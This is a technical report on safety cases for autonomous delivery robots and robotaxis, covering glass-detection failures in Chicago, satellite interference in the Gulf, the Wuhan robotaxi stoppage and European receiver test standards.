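| Date and likely time | Sunday 22 March, morning | Tuesday 24 March, about 4 p.m. |
| Human role | People step in when necessary | A person always monitors the robot |
| Company's explanation | Three sensor systems missed the glass at once | Muted light hid the glass, and an operator chose a route through the shelter |
| What changed | Slower driving near shelters and better software for glass, with new hardware to follow | A firm rule never to drive through shelters, with more operator training |

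Serve gave its explanation in the Chicago Sun-Times' *Delivery robot apologizes in new bus shelter ad after shattering glass* (2026). Its chief executive, Ali Kashani, described the slower driving in the GRASP Lab article, and Carl Hansen, Coco's head of government relations, gave Coco's explanation in the same article. Neither company appears to have published logs, so these accounts are hard to check.

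Serve's explanation also seems incomplete. According to Popular Science, videos show that the robot was almost halfway past the shelter when it suddenly turned towards it. Failing to detect the glass explains why the robot didn't stop, but not why it turned. Its map may have shown the shelter as open space, so the route-planning software could have chosen a path through it for a minor reason, such as giving a pedestrian more room.

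No evidence ties Coco's crash to its new positioning system. Some people on social media suspected a connection because Coco had announced the system only two weeks earlier. Coco told Popular Science that it was "currently integrating" visual positioning and that the cause had nothing to do with geolocation. Hansen's later account fits that statement, since an operator who chooses to drive between two posts can hit the glass even if the robot's positioning is accurate.

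### Three sensors that missed the same glass

Kashani described Serve's design as "Swiss cheese". Each layer of protection has holes, but a hazard gets through only if the holes line up. As part of a safety case, the argument might run:

- Claim: the robot detects any fixed obstacle in time to stop.
- Evidence: each sensor system rarely misses an obstacle in tests.
- Assumption: when one system misses an obstacle, the others usually detect it.

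The crash contradicts the claim, probably because the assumption fails for glass. *GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that laser light may pass through a pane, bounce away or return too weakly to measure. A camera pointed at the same pane mostly records the scene behind it or a reflection. Lidar and cameras work differently, but both can miss clean glass. *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that lidar detects glass reliably only at close range and when the beam hits the pane nearly head-on.

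Suppose each of three systems misses one obstacle in 100. If the misses are unrelated, all three fail together once in a million approaches. Now suppose the systems miss only clean glass in flat light, which the robot meets on one approach in 50, and each has an independent 50% chance of missing it. Each system still misses one obstacle in 100, but all three fail together once in 400 approaches. Testing the systems separately gives the same results in both situations, so engineers have to test them together, on the obstacles that all three are most likely to miss.

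Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, suspects that changing light and reflections contributed, though he says it is hard to know. He says dirt and snow make a shelter's glass easier to detect in winter, and rain can wash it clear. Serve had started in Chicago the previous September, so this was its first spring there. If Kumar is right, Serve would have learned little about detecting clean glass from driving past dirty shelters all winter.

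Another reason past trips are weak evidence is that a robot driving along the footway beside a shelter doesn't hit the glass, whether or not its sensors detect it. A robot could therefore complete thousands of uneventful trips without ever detecting the shelter walls. Serve could check this by replaying recordings of trips past known shelters and counting how often each sensor system detected the glass, and how often none did.

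#### What ultrasound adds

Glass reflects ultrasound, so an ultrasonic sensor can detect a pane that light-based sensors miss. Delivery robots from another company, Avride, carry ultrasonic sensors along with cameras and lidar (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Kashani didn't name the three sensors that failed on the Serve robot. If one was ultrasonic, the glass's transparency can't be the only reason all three failed, and Serve would also have to examine that sensor's range, its direction or how the software used its readings.

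*Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots* (Hopkins, Murali and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of ultrasound on a small drone. The software looks for the bright spot that a light-based depth sensor records when it faces glass, and uses the ultrasonic distance to discard objects behind the pane. With objects behind the glass, the software detected 80% of the spots on a head-on approach, compared with 66% without ultrasound. When the drone approached at an angle of only five degrees, the software detected 41% with or without ultrasound.

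A delivery robot has an easier task, because it can stop for an obstacle without mapping its outline. An ultrasonic reading of one metre may be enough to tell it to stop. But a robot that turns towards a shelter from the footway approaches the long wall at a shallow angle, and much of the sound may bounce away from the sensor. Developers should test approaches from many angles, because a head-on test would probably make the sensor look better than it is.

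Better software can also improve glass detection without a new sensor. Guo and colleagues use a camera to find glass panes and lidar returns from their solid frames to locate them. Their system deletes a pane from its map if later measurements show that it crosses a walkable floor. Over 2.1 kilometres of driving in and around buildings, the system mapped 82% of the glass with an ordinary camera and 85% with a panoramic one. The best earlier method they tested mapped 61%.

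That is a large improvement, but it leaves at least 15% of the glass off the map. False walls are a problem too, although the system produced 5 to 17 times fewer of them than earlier methods. Its map divides space into one-metre cells, so one falsely occupied cell on a footway 1.5 metres wide would leave a half-metre gap, too narrow for a robot 0.6 metres wide. A sidewalk version would need smaller cells.

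### An operator who looks through the robot's cameras

According to Machi, in *Debrief*, remote pilots drove Coco's robots from 2020 until early 2026, and Audacy's *Delivery robot goes viral after shattering West Town bus shelter glass* reports that a human always monitors them. Hansen said the operator "made a decision to navigate around one of the shelter posts through the shelter". It isn't clear from this whether the operator was steering or approving a route that the software had proposed.

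Hansen also said the crash "was not a sensor malfunction", although he acknowledged that muted light had made the glass hard for the sensors to detect. A working sensor may still miss clear glass in poor light, and ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard. Attributing the crash to operator error therefore doesn't settle whether the sensors were adequate.

The failed claim, that an operator will stop the robot from hitting an obstacle its sensors have missed, assumes that the operator has information the sensors lack. But the operator relies on pictures from the robot's cameras, so if the glass doesn't show up in them, the operator and the software miss it for the same reason. At 5 miles per hour, a reflection that becomes visible two metres away leaves less than a second to react.

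However, operators can make up for a poor picture with general knowledge, such as the fact that the gap between a bus shelter's posts usually contains glass. Coco's new rule applies this knowledge by forbidding operators to drive through a shelter "regardless of perceived visibility". They now have to recognise the shelter by its posts, roof and bench instead of judging whether a gap is empty.

The rule is sensible, but it should have more evidence behind it than a training record. Coco could show operators recorded approaches that include clean shelters in flat light, then count how often they choose a route through one. Coco should mix these clips in with ordinary deliveries, because operators who know the test is about shelters will look for them.

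Operator training also won't help robots that run without a remote driver, so Coco would have to build the rule into their software. A general collision check, like the one that lets Serve's robots override a supervisor's command, may not be enough, because it would miss the glass too if it used the same sensors.

### Slowing down and keeping away

Serve's robots now slow down near bus shelters. This helps most if a sensor can detect the glass late. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 3 metres per second squared, a robot stops in these distances:

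| Speed | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| 11 mph | 5.0 m |
| 5 mph | 1.3 m |
| 2 mph | 0.3 m |

A sensor that detects glass only from one metre away is adequate at 2 miles per hour but useless at 11. If no sensor detects the glass, a slower robot still hits it, but the impact energy at 2 miles per hour is about a sixth of that at 5.

A stronger rule would forbid the robot from entering a marked zone around each shelter. This would protect the glass even when every sensor misses it, because the software needs only a map of the shelters. JCDecaux, the company that maintains Chicago's bus shelters, presumably has a list of their locations. Shop windows, glass railings and new shelters would have to be added to the map separately.

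The slow zone and the no-entry zone both depend on position, but the slow zone tolerates much larger errors. If the slow zone begins 15 metres from a shelter and the robot needs 5 metres to slow down, its position estimate can be wrong by about 10 metres along the street and it will still slow down in time. A no-entry zone that extends one metre from the glass fails once the error across the street exceeds one metre. Widening that zone to cover the 3.1-metre median error that Dubiner and colleagues measured after fusion would close most footways to the robot.

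Matching camera images to a scanned site map might make a narrow no-entry zone practical, if Niantic's accuracy claims hold on a moving robot. The robot could also recognise the shelter by its roof and posts, then keep away from the space between them. That rule doesn't need a satellite position or a map, but the camera picture must be clear enough to show the roof and posts. A developer could use both methods and have the robot keep away if either one indicates a shelter.

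Using a map to avoid glass makes obstacle avoidance depend on localisation. A robot with a false position can still stop for any obstacle its sensors detect, but it loses the map's protection against glass they miss. Engineers should therefore repeat the shelter tests with altered positions, including one that puts the robot on the opposite sidewalk, where the map may show no shelter.

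## When a whole fleet is affected at once: Gulf satellite interference and the Wuhan stoppage

The Chicago robots crashed one at a time, but satellite interference or a fault in shared software or a shared network can affect every vehicle in a city at once. Safety engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several supposedly independent safeguards or vehicles together. A safety case for a single vehicle usually assumes that traffic can get past it if it stops and that a remote operator is free to help, but neither assumption is reliable when a hundred vehicles stop at the same time.

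Two events in March 2026 tested these assumptions. War caused satellite interference in Gulf cities where robotaxis were carrying passengers. Then, on 31 March, at least 100 robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China, and their operator has not disclosed why.

### Interference in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Between then and 7 March, Lloyd's List's *GNSS interference incidents in the Middle East Gulf are on the rise* counted 3,719 incidents affecting 2,694 ships, typically for seven to eight hours each. The totals depend on how analysts count. For 7 March alone, Lloyd's List gives 559 affected ships, while *GPS Jamming Rises 55% in a Week in the Middle East Gulf*, by the maritime data company Windward, gives more than 1,650. Windward also found at least 30 clusters of jamming, some on land.

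The number of ships affected is a poor guide to what happened on the roads. UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026) explains that many ships use only the original civilian GPS signal, whereas newer receivers can use several. But road users had trouble too. In Dawn's *Ships on land and cars in the sea* (2026), a Dubai delivery driver says a 10-to-15-minute trip took 30 minutes because his map froze and then kept rerouting him. Other people's phones placed them at sea or in cities hundreds of kilometres away. An aerospace security expert told the news agency AFP that the interference was probably a defence against Iranian drones and missiles, so it was probably not meant to mislead cars.

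Robotaxi companies reacted within days. Huang, in *China's Top Three Robotaxi Firms Suspend Some Services in Middle East*, described the position on 3 March:

| Company | Suspended | Running |
|---|---|---|
| WeRide | Dubai fleet, moved into indoor car parks | Services in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh |
| Apollo Go (Baidu) | Testing across the United Arab Emirates | Commercial service in Abu Dhabi |
| Pony.ai | Testing in Dubai | Testing in Doha, after a short suspension |

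A WeRide employee mentioned possible attacks and falling debris, and Apollo Go cited transport safety and operational order. Nobody in Huang's report blamed the suspensions on cars losing their position. Therefore, neither the suspensions nor the services that kept running show whether the cars could cope with interference.

The companies soon expanded again. By early April, WeRide and Uber were running cars in Dubai with no safety monitor on board, according to Semafor's *Gulf countries roll out more autonomous taxis* (2026). Apollo Go followed in August, according to Cabral's *Uber and Baidu start driverless taxi service in Dubai* (2026).

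### What Autogo's claim would need

Autogo, an Abu Dhabi company, began commercial service on Yas Island on 13 March, during the interference. An executive at its parent company, K2, told The National that the cars constantly check their satellite position against camera and lidar data. If they find an anomaly, he said, the system "automatically discards the false signal" and uses its other sensors to keep an accurate position.

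In a safety case, that statement would become three claims: the car detects a false position, the false position has no lasting effect on the fused estimate, and the remaining sensors are accurate enough to continue. Autogo doesn't appear to have published a detection rate, detection time or position errors, though it says it tested the cars over "tens of thousands of kilometres". Even 50,000 kilometres without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that failures happen less than once in about 17,000 kilometres. The strength of that evidence would also depend on how many of those kilometres had interference.

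The Yas Island trips could supply much better evidence. Autogo could use the logs from March and April to reconstruct each car's true path from surveyed landmarks, then report the largest error in the car's estimated position before each false signal stopped affecting it. It should also count how often the safety officer on board took over or staff in the command centre overrode the car. A reporter for The National took one ride in which the officer never touched the wheel, but a single ride provides little evidence about rare failures.

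Success against this interference would be weak evidence that a car can resist spoofing aimed at it. Even the simplest check rejects a position that jumps 100 kilometres out to sea. The FusionRipper attack moved the position estimate gradually, and its main target was Baidu's Apollo software. Autogo works with Apollo Go in Abu Dhabi, so its cars may use a later version of that software. Autogo would need to test separately whether this version rejects a slow drift of half a metre, however many large jumps it had rejected.

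Three other conditions belong in the evidence:

- A car may start its trip with a false position. Starting from a known parking bay would keep that error out of the lidar search.
- Satellites also provide the time. The UT Austin Radionavigation Lab notes that GPS synchronises clocks on ships. If a car uses satellite time for its sensors, discarding the position doesn't correct the clock. At 45 miles per hour, a lidar scan with a time stamp that is wrong by a tenth of a second is 2 metres out of place.
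- Interference can outlast a trip. A test that removes the satellite position for two minutes doesn't represent an eight-hour shift, especially once Autogo expands to other islands. A bridge between islands may give the lidar much less to match than a street of hotels.

### Inside or outside the operational design domain

A developer's simplest choice is to declare interference outside the operational design domain. Instead of showing that the car can drive through interference, the safety case must then show that the car detects it and reaches a minimal risk condition. Every car in the area may have to do both within the same few minutes. In the Gulf, this rule would also have stopped service for long periods. On 16 March, more than two weeks into the war, the Joint Maritime Information Center still called the interference "widespread and consistent" (JMIC, 2026).

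An exclusion can make a fleet look safer than it is, because the operator may leave the hours with interference out of its statistics. Where interference is foreseeable, the better choice is to include it on the streets where the vehicle can manage without satellites, and exclude it elsewhere. For a robotaxi with a lidar map, the rules might be:

| Situation | In the domain? | Response |
|---|---|---|
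| Interference on a well-mapped street | Yes | Ignore satellites and continue by map matching |
| Interference before a trip | Only at a known parking bay | Confirm the position there or don't start |
| Interference on a road with few landmarks | No | Avoid the road, or leave it at the next safe exit |
| Interference and a lost lidar match | No | Stop clear of traffic while the motion estimate is still accurate |

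The last response has to be quick. If the wheel sensors mismeasure distance by 1%, the error in the car's estimated position along the road reaches Reid and colleagues' freeway limit of 1.40 metres after 140 metres, or seven seconds at 45 miles per hour. The car therefore needs to have a stopping place selected before it loses the lidar match.

A sidewalk robot that relies more on satellites would have a smaller operating domain, which would include only the crossings its cameras can identify without a satellite position.

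### How an operator could know that interference has begun

False positions are harder to detect than jamming. JMIC analysts looked for impossible movement, such as large merchant ships apparently travelling faster than 30 knots, and found several hundred ships with abnormal positions. The same check on a car would catch only crude errors. If the car received one satellite position a second and the check rejected speeds above 100 miles per hour, any jump shorter than about 45 metres would pass. Comparing the satellite position with wheel sensors and lidar is far more sensitive. JMIC similarly advises mariners to check the satellite position against radar, visual bearings and water depth.

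A fleet operator can also compare vehicles with one another. Suppose 50 cars are on the road and each raises a false position alarm in one minute out of every 100. If the alarms are unrelated, five or more cars will raise one in the same minute about once in five days, so five simultaneous alarms are a good reason to suspect a shared cause. The calculation fails if the cars are queuing beside the same glass tower, so the operator should check that they are in different places. The comparison doesn't help against an attacker who targets a single car, and could lead the operator to mistake the attack for a fault in that car.

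A fixed receiver on the depot roof offers another check. If its reported position shifts by 10 metres, something is wrong with the signal or the receiver. It detects only interference that reaches the depot, but a few more receivers around the city would cost little compared with a fleet of robotaxis.

Official warnings are useful because they don't depend on the operator's equipment, but they lack detail. An operator in Abu Dhabi can learn from a maritime advisory that interference is expected, but not which streets it will reach or when.

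### A solar storm with a day's warning

Natural events can also degrade satellite positioning across a whole region. On 11 November 2025, an intense solar flare peaked at 10:04 UTC, and within an hour scientists detected a cloud of charged particles leaving the Sun at about 1,500 kilometres per second. GPS Daily's *ESA actively monitoring severe space weather event* (2025) reports that the European Space Agency expected the cloud to reach Earth on the evening of 12 November or early the next morning.

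The position errors that researchers later measured came from a geomagnetic storm that followed several eruptions that month, not from the flare itself. ScienceAlert's *A Solar Storm Caused GPS Chaos Across The US* describes the study, which Endawoke Yizengaw of The Aerospace Corporation and colleagues published in *Geophysical Research Letters* (2026). The team combined data from aurora cameras and a network of fixed satellite receivers. During the storm, patches of uneven electron density formed in the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere. Satellite signals passing through these patches fluctuated rapidly in strength, an effect called scintillation. In some regions, horizontal position errors exceeded 10 metres.

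Scintillation is common near the poles and the equator, but scientists had never recorded it this strong across so much of the middle latitudes. According to Gizmodo's *A Solar Superstorm Caused a GPS Glitch*, the storm peaked for around six hours, and the disturbances stretched nearly from coast to coast and as far south as Florida.

An error of 10 metres is more than 17 times Reid and colleagues' limit for sideways error on a freeway, and could put a sidewalk robot on the wrong side of a street. TechRadar's *Researchers report on a solar storm that caused a GPS glitch* notes that the study describes no specific incident with a self-driving car, although some headlines said the error was enough to crash one. A robotaxi that matches lidar to a map should barely need the satellite position at such times, if its fusion filter gives that position little weight.

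Tractors have no such map of a field. During a stronger storm in May 2024, farmers reported that GPS-guided tractors veered 10 to 20 metres off course or lost their position entirely, according to NSF's *Space weather impacts on GPS extend to polar regions*. Younas (2025), in *Spatio-Temporal Evolution of Mid-Latitude GPS Scintillation and Position Errors*, measured errors of up to 70 metres in the central United States for a positioning technique that is normally accurate to centimetres or decimetres. A second technique, which corrects positions with data from a reference station, also became unstable. A safety case therefore can't assume that corrections will remove a storm's effects.

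Unlike an attack, a solar storm often comes with a warning. DTN's *More Severe Solar Storm Impact* (2025) reports that US forecasters warned on 12 November of larger errors and loss of satellite signals, but expected the main effects poleward of 55 degrees latitude. An operator in Florida who relied on that boundary might have taken no precautions. A forecast is still enough reason to run a fleet more cautiously for a day, for instance by raising the stated uncertainty of every satellite position and postponing trips on roads with few landmarks. Onboard checks are needed to determine whether the storm is affecting a particular vehicle.

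### What happened in Wuhan

The best-known example of many driverless vehicles stopping at once happened in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Police began receiving calls about stationary Apollo Go cars at about 8:57 p.m., according to *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026). A traffic officer estimated that at least 100 cars were affected (The Standard, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*). Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city (Singh, *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*), and it isn't clear why only some stopped.

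TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) describes some cars standing in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing, instead of pulling over. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Local media reported that some stayed in their cars for nearly two hours.

Police said nobody was hurt, but accounts differ on whether there were collisions. A report by the news agency EFE, published by Infobae as *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026), says there were no accidents, while Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) mentions minor collisions. A commentary on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says several drivers ran into the back of stopped cars. A company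 that cites Wuhan as proof that a mass stop is harmless would have to resolve this disagreement.

The cause is also uncertain. The police's preliminary finding was "system failure". 凤凰网 reports, without naming a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a minimal-risk stop. In 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a passenger says a customer service agent told him there was a network fault, which fits that explanation. The article adds that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause in September. Nothing published so far shows that the cars lost track of their position.

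Chinese authorities treated the stoppage as a problem for the whole industry. They suspended Baidu's service in Wuhan and stopped issuing permits for new robotaxis, test projects and cities, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. They gradually resumed issuing permits after a national safety review ended in late June, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). By August, passengers could again order cars in some of Wuhan's outer districts, where the roads are simpler.

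### Why a safe stop for one car can be dangerous for a hundred

A good argument for stopping is that a car that can't confirm its systems are working could kill someone if it keeps driving, while a stationary car with its hazard lights on usually causes only a delay. An unnamed industry source quoted by 金融科技日报 defends the Wuhan stops on these grounds and compares them with those in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights and Waymo's cars stopped.

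That argument treats each stop as a separate event. Suppose every vehicle in a fleet of 1,000 spends about nine hours a year stopped by a fault, or 0.1% of the time. If the faults are unrelated, one vehicle is stopped at any moment on average, and the chance of finding ten or more stopped together is about one in nine million. But if a single cause stops the whole fleet for nine hours once a year, each vehicle still has the same 0.1% rate. The two situations look identical in a safety case that reports only the rate per vehicle.

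Cars that all stop at once spend longer in the road than cars that stop on separate days, because recovery crews are limited. Suppose a city has 20 crews and each needs 20 minutes to clear a car. A hundred cars that stop on separate days spend a total of 2,000 minutes in the road. If they all stop at once, the crews need five rounds to clear them, the last cars are in the road for 100 minutes, and the total is 6,000 minutes. If each stopped car has the same risk of a collision every minute, the simultaneous stop causes three times as many collisions on average. With 200 cars and the same crews, the total rises to 22,000 minutes, nearly four times as much for twice as many cars.

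The risk per minute also changes. A traffic jam slows other drivers, which makes collisions less severe, but it also delays ambulances and recovery crews. Two cars stopped in neighbouring lanes can close a road that one would only narrow.

If the Wuhan cars lost only their connection, they could still have used their cameras, lidar and maps to reach the side of the road. 凤凰网 reports that a draft Chinese national standard, completed in June, would require a car to respond reasonably by itself when communications or remote assistance fail. A car that has lost its position can't rely on its map to find a hard shoulder, so it would have to find the edge of the road by camera and lidar.

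### One operator and twenty robots

Delivery companies are giving each remote operator more robots to supervise. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, reports that one operator for the South Korean service Baemin now supervises more than 20 robots, up from two or three when the service began. Interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth over the same period, so the operator's ordinary workload may have stayed about the same. But the number of robots that can call for help at once has grown roughly eightfold.

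An illustrative calculation shows the effect. Suppose one operator supervises 20 robots, each robot calls for help once every two hours, and a call takes two minutes. The operator is busy for a third of the time, and a robot waits about half a minute on average. If interference makes all 20 robots call together, the operator needs 40 minutes to answer them:

| | Ordinary day | All 20 call at once |
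|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 0.5 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Longest wait | Usually a few minutes | 38 minutes |
| Robots answered within five minutes | Nearly all | 3 |

Answering all 20 robots within five minutes would take seven operators, or about one for every three robots, which is close to the ratio Baemin started with. A larger company has the same problem, because 100 operators with 2,000 robots still have 20 each.

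The queue may never clear if the interference continues. A robot that makes 40 crossings in a ten-hour day reaches one every 15 minutes. If an operator has to spend one minute confirming its position at each crossing, 20 robots create 80 minutes of work an hour. An operator working without breaks could keep up with only 15 robots.

The order in which operators answer calls matters more than the average wait. A robot can wait on a wide sidewalk for half an hour with little harm, but not in the road. If a crossing takes seven seconds, about 16 of the 2,000 robots will be in the road when the interference begins. The 100 operators could attend to all of them immediately if the software put those robots first. The software would have to identify them from their cameras, not their map positions.

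This plan depends on the connection between the robots and the operators. JMIC warned ships in the Gulf to expect less reliable communications along with the satellite interference. In Wuhan, the passenger who was told of a network fault reached customer service within seconds of pressing the SOS button, but 凤凰网 reports that the buttons and screens gave other passengers no effective help. If the same event can disrupt both position signals and communications, the safety case can't count the remote operator as an independent safeguard.

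### A claim about the fleet

A developer can address these problems with a claim about the fleet as a whole, alongside the claims about each vehicle. For 1,000 robotaxis in a city with 20 recovery crews, it might be:

- Event: false or missing satellite positions across the city for eight hours, with the mobile network down for the first hour.
- Claim: no more than 20 cars stop in a traffic lane at the same time.
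- Evidence: simulations of the whole fleet at the busiest hour, and trials in which real cars pull over without satellites or a network connection.
- Defeater: any single event in service that leaves more than 20 cars in traffic lanes.

With a limit of 20, the crews can attend to every stopped car in the first round. The Wuhan stoppage would have exceeded that limit by a factor of at least five.

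Several measures could help a fleet meet the claim. Cars that can still locate themselves by lidar should finish their trips, while the operator stops sending out more cars. Cars that can't should leave the traffic lane. One car can usually find a free stretch of kerb, but 30 cars leaving the same elevated road could block the exit. The operator could avoid this by limiting how many cars are on any one elevated road and giving each a different place to stop. The cars would have to store those places in advance in case the network fails too.

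Differences between vehicles can also limit a common-cause failure. If every car has the same software and alarm threshold, a weak disturbance that stops one may stop them all. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest staging updates, which would help if an update is faulty, but not if the old and new software share a flaw or if a cloud service that every car depends on fails.

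## Reproducing the failures in tests: European receiver standards and the Warwick framework

Before a war or a network fault occurs, an operator needs to know whether its vehicles will stop safely, but most countries forbid companies to transmit false satellite signals on a public street. Test engineers therefore have to reproduce these failures elsewhere, and two European methods do this for the satellite receiver. EN 16803-3, a standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), plays signals to a receiver in a laboratory. The Confidence Validation Framework, which the University of Warwick presented in June 2026, starts from a driving manoeuvre and simulates the satellite signals a vehicle would receive during it.

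Both methods produce evidence about a receiver. A safety case also needs evidence about the fusion software, the monitor and the vehicle's response, which a developer has to obtain in other ways.

### How record and replay works

The basic method, called record and replay, comes from CEN's *EN 16803-2* (2020), which covers reception without interference. CEN's *EN 16803-3* (2020) adds jamming and spoofing. Two laboratories share the work:

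1. A laboratory that specialises in satellite navigation drives a test vehicle along a planned route. It records the raw satellite signals and, with much more accurate equipment, the vehicle's true path.
2. It checks the recording with a benchmark receiver and packages it with a description of the drive.
3. A general radio laboratory plays the recording to the receiver under test, which computes positions as if it were on that drive.
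4. The second laboratory repeats the test with jamming or spoofing and measures how much worse the positions become.

CEN chose this method because it wanted tests that were representative, repeatable, rapid and affordable. Repeatability is the biggest advantage over driving. Two receivers driven down the same street an hour apart face different conditions, but a replay gives both the same satellite signals, including reflections and the effects of a passing bus. An engineer who isn't a satellite specialist can run the test and repeat it after each software update.

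For jamming tests, the laboratory adds interference to signals recorded on a real drive, so it can use any street that has been recorded. Spoofing tests combine false signals with simulated versions of the genuine ones, so they may lack the reflections found on a real street and may therefore miss a difficult case. The motion check that Humphreys and colleagues tested in Austin would have missed the subtlest attack among the tallest buildings.

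CEN's *EN 16803-4* (2024) sets rules for making the recordings, so that urban recordings from different laboratories should lead to the same conclusion about a receiver. This helps buyers compare receivers, but a typical urban recording may be easier for a receiver than one made at a delivery company's worst crossing. The company could use the CEN procedure to record that crossing itself.

### What the laboratory measures

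Under EN 16803-3, the laboratory measures a receiver's accuracy, availability, continuity, integrity and timing, including how long it takes to get its first position. Continuity means that a service available at the start of an operation lasts until the end. For each quantity, the laboratory compares the disturbed run with the undisturbed one.

Accuracy results usually take the form of a curve that gives the share of errors below each size. CEN's technical report *CEN/TR 17475* (2020), which prepared the ground for the standard, discusses how many measurements such a curve needs. It cites the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which for *N* independent measurements is:

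P(largest gap between measured and true curves > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

A laboratory needs about 18,400 independent measurements to get the whole curve right to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. At one position a second, that would take just over five hours, but a real test must run longer because errors beside a building change slowly, so consecutive measurements aren't independent. A precision of one percentage point is still far too coarse to establish a failure rate of one in ten million.

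Missing positions complicate the calculation. Suppose two receivers stay within 3 metres of the true position for the first nine minutes of a ten-minute test. In the last minute, receiver A reports positions up to 20 metres off and receiver B reports nothing. B looks more accurate if the laboratory ignores missing positions, but A has better availability, at 100% against 90%. CEN/TR 17475 devotes a separate analysis to lost measurements for this reason, but no statistical correction can settle which receiver is safer. A robot with receiver B can detect the loss and wait at the kerb, while one with receiver A may cross in the wrong place unless A's stated uncertainty rose with the error.

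Developers also need to adapt the integrity measure. CEN/TR 17475 defines integrity risk as the probability that the true error exceeds the protection level, without reference to an alert limit. This definition counts misleading and hazardously misleading positions alike, so a developer has to add the alert limit for each manoeuvre to separate them.

EN 16803-2 sets no minimum performance, because the same test may be used for a road-toll device and a driverless car. Saying that a receiver "was tested to EN 16803" therefore doesn't show that it is good enough. The safety case has to give the results and explain why they are adequate for a particular street. The standards also cover the detection of spoofing and jamming in less depth than position, and EN 16803-3 puts warnings of them in an informative annex, which isn't binding.

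### What a receiver-only test leaves out

EN 16803-2 limits its replay procedure to terminals that use satellites alone. CEN considered replaying data from other sensors, especially motion sensors, "not mature enough to be standardized today". Laboratories would need standard connections into each product and agreed models of sensor error. The 2024 part sets requirements for recording inertial and optical data, which makes such tests easier to prepare. Two projects are working on test methods for vehicles. *GNSS Signal Integrity and Cyber Security Testbed for Autonomous Mobility* describes one funded by ESA. The other is Swedish and runs until 2028, according to Vinnova's *GNSS Positioning Robustness Test and Analysis Methods (GRoTeAM)*.

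Without the other sensors, a laboratory can't reproduce the moments of uncertainty that FusionRipper exploited, because they arise in the fusion filter, not the receiver. It also can't evaluate a monitor that compares satellite positions with camera images, since the bench has no camera.

Replaying a recorded drive also leaves out the vehicle's response. If a false position makes a real car steer left, its cameras get a different view, its motion sensors register the turn, and it receives the next satellite signals in a slightly different place. In a replay, the vehicle continues along its original path whatever the receiver reports. The test can therefore measure a 0.9-metre error but can't show whether the car would have left its lane.

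### From a driving manoeuvre to a satellite signal

Higgins and Zidan (2026) present Warwick's method in *A Confidence Validation Framework for PNT*. PNT stands for positioning, navigation and timing. The university developed the framework with Vodafone, Britain's National Physical Laboratory and Spirent, which makes satellite-signal simulators. ESA funded the project.

In workshops, the researchers identified about 90 attributes that might affect a positioning system's performance on the road. These include the satellite systems in use, correction services, the antenna, the atmosphere, nearby buildings, resistance to jamming and spoofing, and alternatives such as inertial sensors. The researchers are preparing recommendations for ISO 34503, a standard for describing operational design domains. If ISO adopted them, a developer could specify reception conditions as systematically as rain or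 road type.

A test starts with a scenario from Safety Pool, a shared database of driving situations that Warwick runs. Software converts the vehicle's path into satellite signals, and a simulator feeds them to a real receiver by cable or over the air inside a laboratory. The researchers compare the positions the receiver calculates with the path in the scenario, then change one attribute and repeat the test.

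The trial used a small part of this range. Its main manoeuvres were a right turn at a T-junction and a left turn at a crossroads with two pedestrians. The team tested a u-blox receiver and a NovAtel one, with two types of antenna. They varied the antenna's orientation, switched two correction services on and off, and changed temperature and humidity in some runs.

Changes in configuration affected the largest errors and short-term position stability differently, so a single accuracy figure couldn't describe a receiver. Higgins and Zidan also found that the NovAtel receiver could have large horizontal errors even when its satellite count and geometry seemed acceptable. They conclude that these two indicators are useful but insufficient on their own.

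The usual measure of geometry is horizontal dilution of precision (HDOP), which describes how errors in the measured distances carry over into the position:

typical horizontal error ≈ HDOP × typical distance error

HDOP depends only on the directions of the satellites. If they are well spread across the sky, HDOP might be 1, and distance errors of 1 metre then produce a position error of about 1 metre. If a reflection lengthens the measured distance to one satellite by 30 metres, HDOP is still 1, so a monitor that checks only HDOP and the number of satellites would accept the position. The VAIPOSA simulations only reduced the number of satellites and didn't test this harder case.

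The Warwick trial doesn't show how often large errors would occur in traffic, because the antenna's orientation varied over 180 degrees, far more than an antenna on a car roof would tilt on any road. The finding gives developers a reason to record true error alongside the indicators, but it isn't an estimate of how often the indicators mislead.

The slides also describe the interference testing as "a limited step" towards stress testing, and the main results concern ordinary reception. ESA's *Final Presentation available for NAVISP EL3-033* (2026) lists stronger interference and more types of receiver as future work. Higgins and Zidan state that the trial doesn't certify any system for deployment.

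Testing every combination of the 90 attributes would be impossible, because even with only two settings each there would be about 10²⁷ combinations. Test designers often cover every pair of settings instead, which ten well-chosen runs can do if each attribute has two settings. Covering pairs is a sensible start for finding faults that interact, but a failure may need three conditions, such as a glass tower, a weak lidar match and a car pulling away from a junction. The developer has to choose those combinations from known failures.

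### Trials with vehicles in real interference

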